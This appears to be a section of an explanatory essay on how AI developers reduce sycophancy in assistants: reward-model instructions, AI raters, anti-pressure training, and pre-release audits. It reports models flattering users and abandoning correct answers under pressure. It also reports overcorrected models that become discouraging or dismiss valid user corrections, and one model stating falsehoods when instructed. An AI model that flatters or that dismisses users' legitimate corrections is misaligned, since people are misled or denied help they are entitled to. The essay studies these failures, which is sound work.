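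Asking for consent makes the sample even less typical, because people who welcome criticism might be more likely to agree. It also makes the sample smaller. If a tenth of users agreed to follow-ups, the 2,500 daily answers would fall to 250. Asking is still better than collecting the data secretly. Users also need to know what their answers will train the assistant to do if their consent is to mean much, and Anderson and colleagues want companies to disclose this for each mode they offer.

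Approval is much easier to collect. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) used a language model to search a million conversations for comments such as "that's wrong" or "thank you", and it found some in about 115,000 of them. At that rate, 10 million conversations a day would supply more than a million examples, over 400 times as many as the survey, without asking users anything. Only 43% of the comments the model picked out matched human labels, but the researchers still improved small models by training them on the favourable ones.

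Such comments contain about 15 negative examples for every positive one, whereas survey answers skew positive. Like ratings, the comments mostly record whether the user was pleased.

Companies also have a reason to choose questions that favour their own growth. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions on how well the answers predicted whether someone would return the next day. Asking people how likely they were to return raised accuracy from 78% to 83%. Asking whether a video was worth their time, or matched their interests, made almost no difference. A company that chose its questions this way would be selecting for return visits again, with the same risk of rewarding flattery.

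Running a test for longer can change which features look profitable. Facebook removed some of its quality measures, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. YouTube's watch time was down 0.5% three weeks after it demoted trashy videos, but had recovered by three months. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the tests that decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks. That is too short to ask users how an assistant's advice had turned out a month later.

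## Can flattery be reduced without a new signal from users?

Developers can remove a good deal of flattery without asking users anything new. They can instruct a reward model to favor truthful answers, have an AI rater apply written principles, train a model to keep correct answers under pressure, and hold back any model that fails a sycophancy test. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported much less sycophancy in their models since 2025, but they changed many things between models, so their results don't show which fix worked.

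A model that learns from these fixes to resist mistaken users may also start to resist correct ones, or become discouraging. A developer who relies on these fixes still won't know what users understood or how they fared afterwards.

### Telling the reward model to value truth

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tried to reduce flattery without new ratings or retraining. A reward model, also called a preference model, reads the conversation before it scores an answer, so they added a short exchange at the start in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. They called the result a "non-sycophantic" preference model.

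Researchers told a version of Claude 1.3 to endorse common misconceptions and had it write 4,096 replies to each one. Different reward models then scored the replies, and each model's top-scoring reply was selected. The ordinary Claude 2 reward model selected truthful replies somewhat less often than the same model instructed to favour them, and much less often than an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary model's selection was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the ideal judge.

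An ideal judge fails only when none of the 4,096 replies is truthful, because even a perfect reward can't select an answer the assistant never writes. The hardest misconceptions were also the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, and telling a model to value truth does little to correct errors it shares with the user. Sharma and colleagues used the instructed model only to choose between finished replies, so they didn't show how an assistant trained on its scores would behave.

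### AI raters and written principles

A developer can expand that one instruction into a set of principles. An AI rater reads a principle, such as "prefer the reply that points out errors affecting the user's decision", and picks between two replies. Its choices then train the reward model just as people's choices would. An AI rater would probably notice the plant plan's $20 loss, which a hurried person might miss. It can also rate every conversation immediately, whereas few users answer surveys.

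Principles help only with the qualities they cover. For Claude 2, AI raters judged whether replies were harmless, but people judged whether they were helpful, so people's preference for agreement could still affect the reward. Badly chosen principles can increase flattery, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with their rubric for social harmony.

Li and colleagues suggest giving user satisfaction less weight where it conflicts with a needed correction and rewarding truthful disagreement. An AI rater could look for those conflicts in the transcript without waiting for users to notice they had been misled.

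OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the principles they train towards. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, and according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company teaches its models to apply the Model Spec using a large and varied set of examples. Anthropic's principles are in Claude's constitution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes training intended to make the model's behaviour match the constitution's values. Neither description separates the effect of the principles from that of other training.

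### Training a model to keep its answer

Developers can also train directly against caving in. They show the model a question, its correct answer and a user's objection, and reward it for keeping the answer. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested whether models trained this way still accept good corrections. They measured two rates:

yielding rate = correct answers abandoned under pressure / all answers that were correct at first

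updating rate = wrong answers corrected after seeing evidence / all answers that were wrong at first

One study measured how often four small models yielded to pressure and how often they updated their answers when given evidence. To apply pressure, the researchers suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" As evidence, they supplied a reference note, such as the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article. A good assistant would rarely yield and often update. Before training, one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, yielded to pressure more often (71% of the time) than it updated on evidence (61%).

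The researchers then trained the models with DPO. In one version, every preferred reply kept a correct answer under pressure. In another, they added pairs in which the preferred reply accepted evidence. The table shows the change in each rate for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

| Questions | Yielding, pressure pairs only | Updating, pressure pairs only | Yielding, both kinds of pair | Updating, both kinds of pair |
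|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Little-known facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Numerical reasoning | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On the fact-checking questions, training the model only to resist pressure made it much less likely to give in, but also much less likely to accept valid corrections. Adding examples of changing an answer for good reason fixed the second problem, but the model then gave in more often on numerical reasoning than it had before any of this training.

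The other models had similar problems. Training on pressure pairs reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those 12, the model became less responsive to at least one form of evidence. The remaining four combinations all involved Qwen3-8B, which rarely yielded before training and yielded more afterward. When models were trained on both kinds of pair, seven of the 16 combinations still failed to improve on both measures.

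*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes another test of overcorrection. The researchers took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly, then had a simulated user suggest the right answer while saying it was unsure. Models that had learned to resist users by imitating examples accepted the right answer only 27 to 47% of the time. The researchers' method, SMART, uses reinforcement learning to improve how a model reasons before it answers. Models trained with SMART accepted the right answer 65 to 80% of the time.

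A model that accepted every suggestion would score 100% on this test, so the score means little without a matching test of wrong suggestions. SMART did well on both tests. Prompting models to reason step by step led one of them to accept even more right answers, but it did little to prevent sycophancy, because the models also found reasons to agree with users who were wrong.

### Testing models before release

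A sycophancy test can keep a sycophantic model from reaching users, though it doesn't improve the model. Until the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI used even its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and the results didn't directly block launches. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over such problems, even if it has only rough measurements or testers' impressions.

Later models have scored better. The GPT-5 scores below come from Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, an online benchmark table. The figures for the Claude 4.5 models come from *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an assessment of claims in the two companies' announcements. Anthropic reported the Sonnet 5 results in June 2026 and the Mythos 5.1 results in September.

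| Model | Compared with | Sycophancy | Reported side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, main version | GPT-4o | 5.2, down from 14.5 | – |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | GPT-4o | 4.0, down from 14.5 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 70–85% lower | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Markedly lower | Slightly more discouraging, dismissive or moralizing |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Earlier Claude models | Lower | Less warm and more discouraging than Mythos 5 |

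The companies used different tests, so the table can't show whose models flatter least. It would help if the companies tested each other's models. In 2025, Anthropic tested its own models alongside OpenAI's and was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except OpenAI's o3.

Anthropic now runs a large simulated audit before each release. For Mythos 5.1, it wrote about 2,100 scenarios and ran about 4,100 sessions. In each session, one AI model played the user and anything else the scenario required, while another scored the tested model's behaviour on several dozen qualities. These include sycophancy, defined as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition", and being a "wet blanket", meaning excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A developer who measures both is less likely to mistake a cold model for an honest one.

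Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios can be unrealistic, that most are in English and that they include limited coverage of very long conversations. Confirmation loops could develop in those long conversations. The judge was an earlier Claude model, Mythos 5, so it could have missed forms of flattery that it was inclined to produce itself.

A model with a good sycophancy score may still be dishonest under other kinds of pressure. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to state things it believed to be false, such as that the moon landing was faked, when a developer instructed it to.

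OpenAI also uses simulated users who react to what the model writes. It reports that GPT-6 Astra broke the company's policies less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the assistant. For factual errors, it tests new models on conversations in which users flagged a mistake. That test uses information from users, but only about mistakes they noticed.

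### When a model stops listening

Sonnet 5 did well on sycophancy in Anthropic's audit but badly on a different kind of test. Shapira and colleagues argue that models defer to users as part of a general tendency to update on whatever they read. They gave frontier models multiple-choice questions along with an answer suggested by the user. Sonnet 5 adopted the suggestion 78% of the time, and Opus 5 only 21%.

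Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also adopted only 27% of suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. Opus 5 was only six percentage points more likely to follow a trustworthy source than a user, while the gap for Sonnet 5 was 20 points. By that measure, Sonnet 5 was better at telling strong support from weak, even though it gave in more often.

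Opus 5 may simply hold its answers more firmly. Yao and colleagues warn that counting changed answers can hide this difference. Comparing a model with itself avoids the problem. When Shapira and colleagues added instructions not to be swayed by the user, models also followed trustworthy sources less often, although the instructions didn't mention those sources. The two effects were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the frontier models.

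The researchers also removed a tiny set of internal connections that supported sycophancy in open models. The models kept most of their other abilities but became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Ma and colleagues likewise found that many of the same components drive both giving in to users and accepting valid corrections. So badly chosen examples aren't the only cause of overcorrection, and developers may need to train and test both behaviours together.

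In another experiment, the researchers told models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see their answers. The models followed users' false suggestions about as often as before, so their deference on factual questions doesn't seem to depend on pleasing someone in the moment. Training on approval could still have created the habit, but replacing satisfaction ratings might not be enough to remove it.

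How firm an assistant should be depends on how often users are right when they object. In an invented example, a flexible assistant keeps 60% of its correct answers when users object and accepts 90% of valid corrections. A firm one keeps 90% of its correct answers but accepts only 30% of valid corrections.

| Assistant | Correct after 100 disputes, if it was right in 80 | Correct after 100 disputes, if it was right in 50 |
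|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 66 | 75 |
| Firm | 78 | 60 |

The firm assistant does better only if it was right in more than two-thirds of disputes. A developer can't learn how often the assistant is right in ordinary use from a benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong objections. The developer could have experts check a sample of real disputes, but only where the facts are public.

A cold tone can make an assistant's advice less useful even when the advice is right. People in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial felt less understood by the challenging assistant and were less inclined to act on its advice. If the plant seller stops reading at the first harsh sentence, the warning about the $20 loss does no good. An AI judge can score a reply for warmth, but it can only estimate how a particular person will react.

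### Where developers still need users

An AI rater can find the fault in the warm reply without a survey of the plant seller. The plan includes the costs and expected income, so the rater can penalize praise that ignores them. It can also penalize a model that abandons a correct sum or praises a poem more because the user wrote it. In each case, the evidence is in the conversation, a reference book or a second run of the same test.

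In the second seller's case, the assistant has misread the cost of a box, and the true figure is in the seller's accounts. The seller can correct the assistant only by telling it the figure, and models discount what users tell them. When Ma and colleagues reworded a reference note as the user's own opinion, Qwen3's updating rate fell from 54% to 40%. Such caution may be reasonable for facts that anyone can look up, but sellers know their own costs best. An AI rater that sees only the transcript can't tell whether a seller has the invoice or is guessing, so training the assistant to resist pressure could teach it to repeat its false warning.

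Developers also learn little from a transcript about why people change their minds. Suppose the first seller writes, "You're right, I'll keep my job." The seller may have followed the calculation or trusted the assistant because it sounded confident. A seller who only trusted it would have given up a profitable business just as easily if the assistant had misread the costs. To find out which, the developer has to ask the seller to explain the reasoning or to judge another plan without help.

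Results are even harder to judge without real users. Anthropic's judge scores whether the model's behaviour is good for the user, but the user is simulated, so nothing happens to them after the conversation. Hindsight simulation can estimate the profit or loss, but it can't show whether this seller is glad a year later to have kept a steady income or still wishes they had tried.

Developers don't need this information about every conversation. They could let AI raters score all of them and use a small number of tests and follow-ups to check the raters. If the raters give top marks to an explanation and most sellers who read it still can't spot the same loss in another plan, the developer knows the principles reward the wrong thing.
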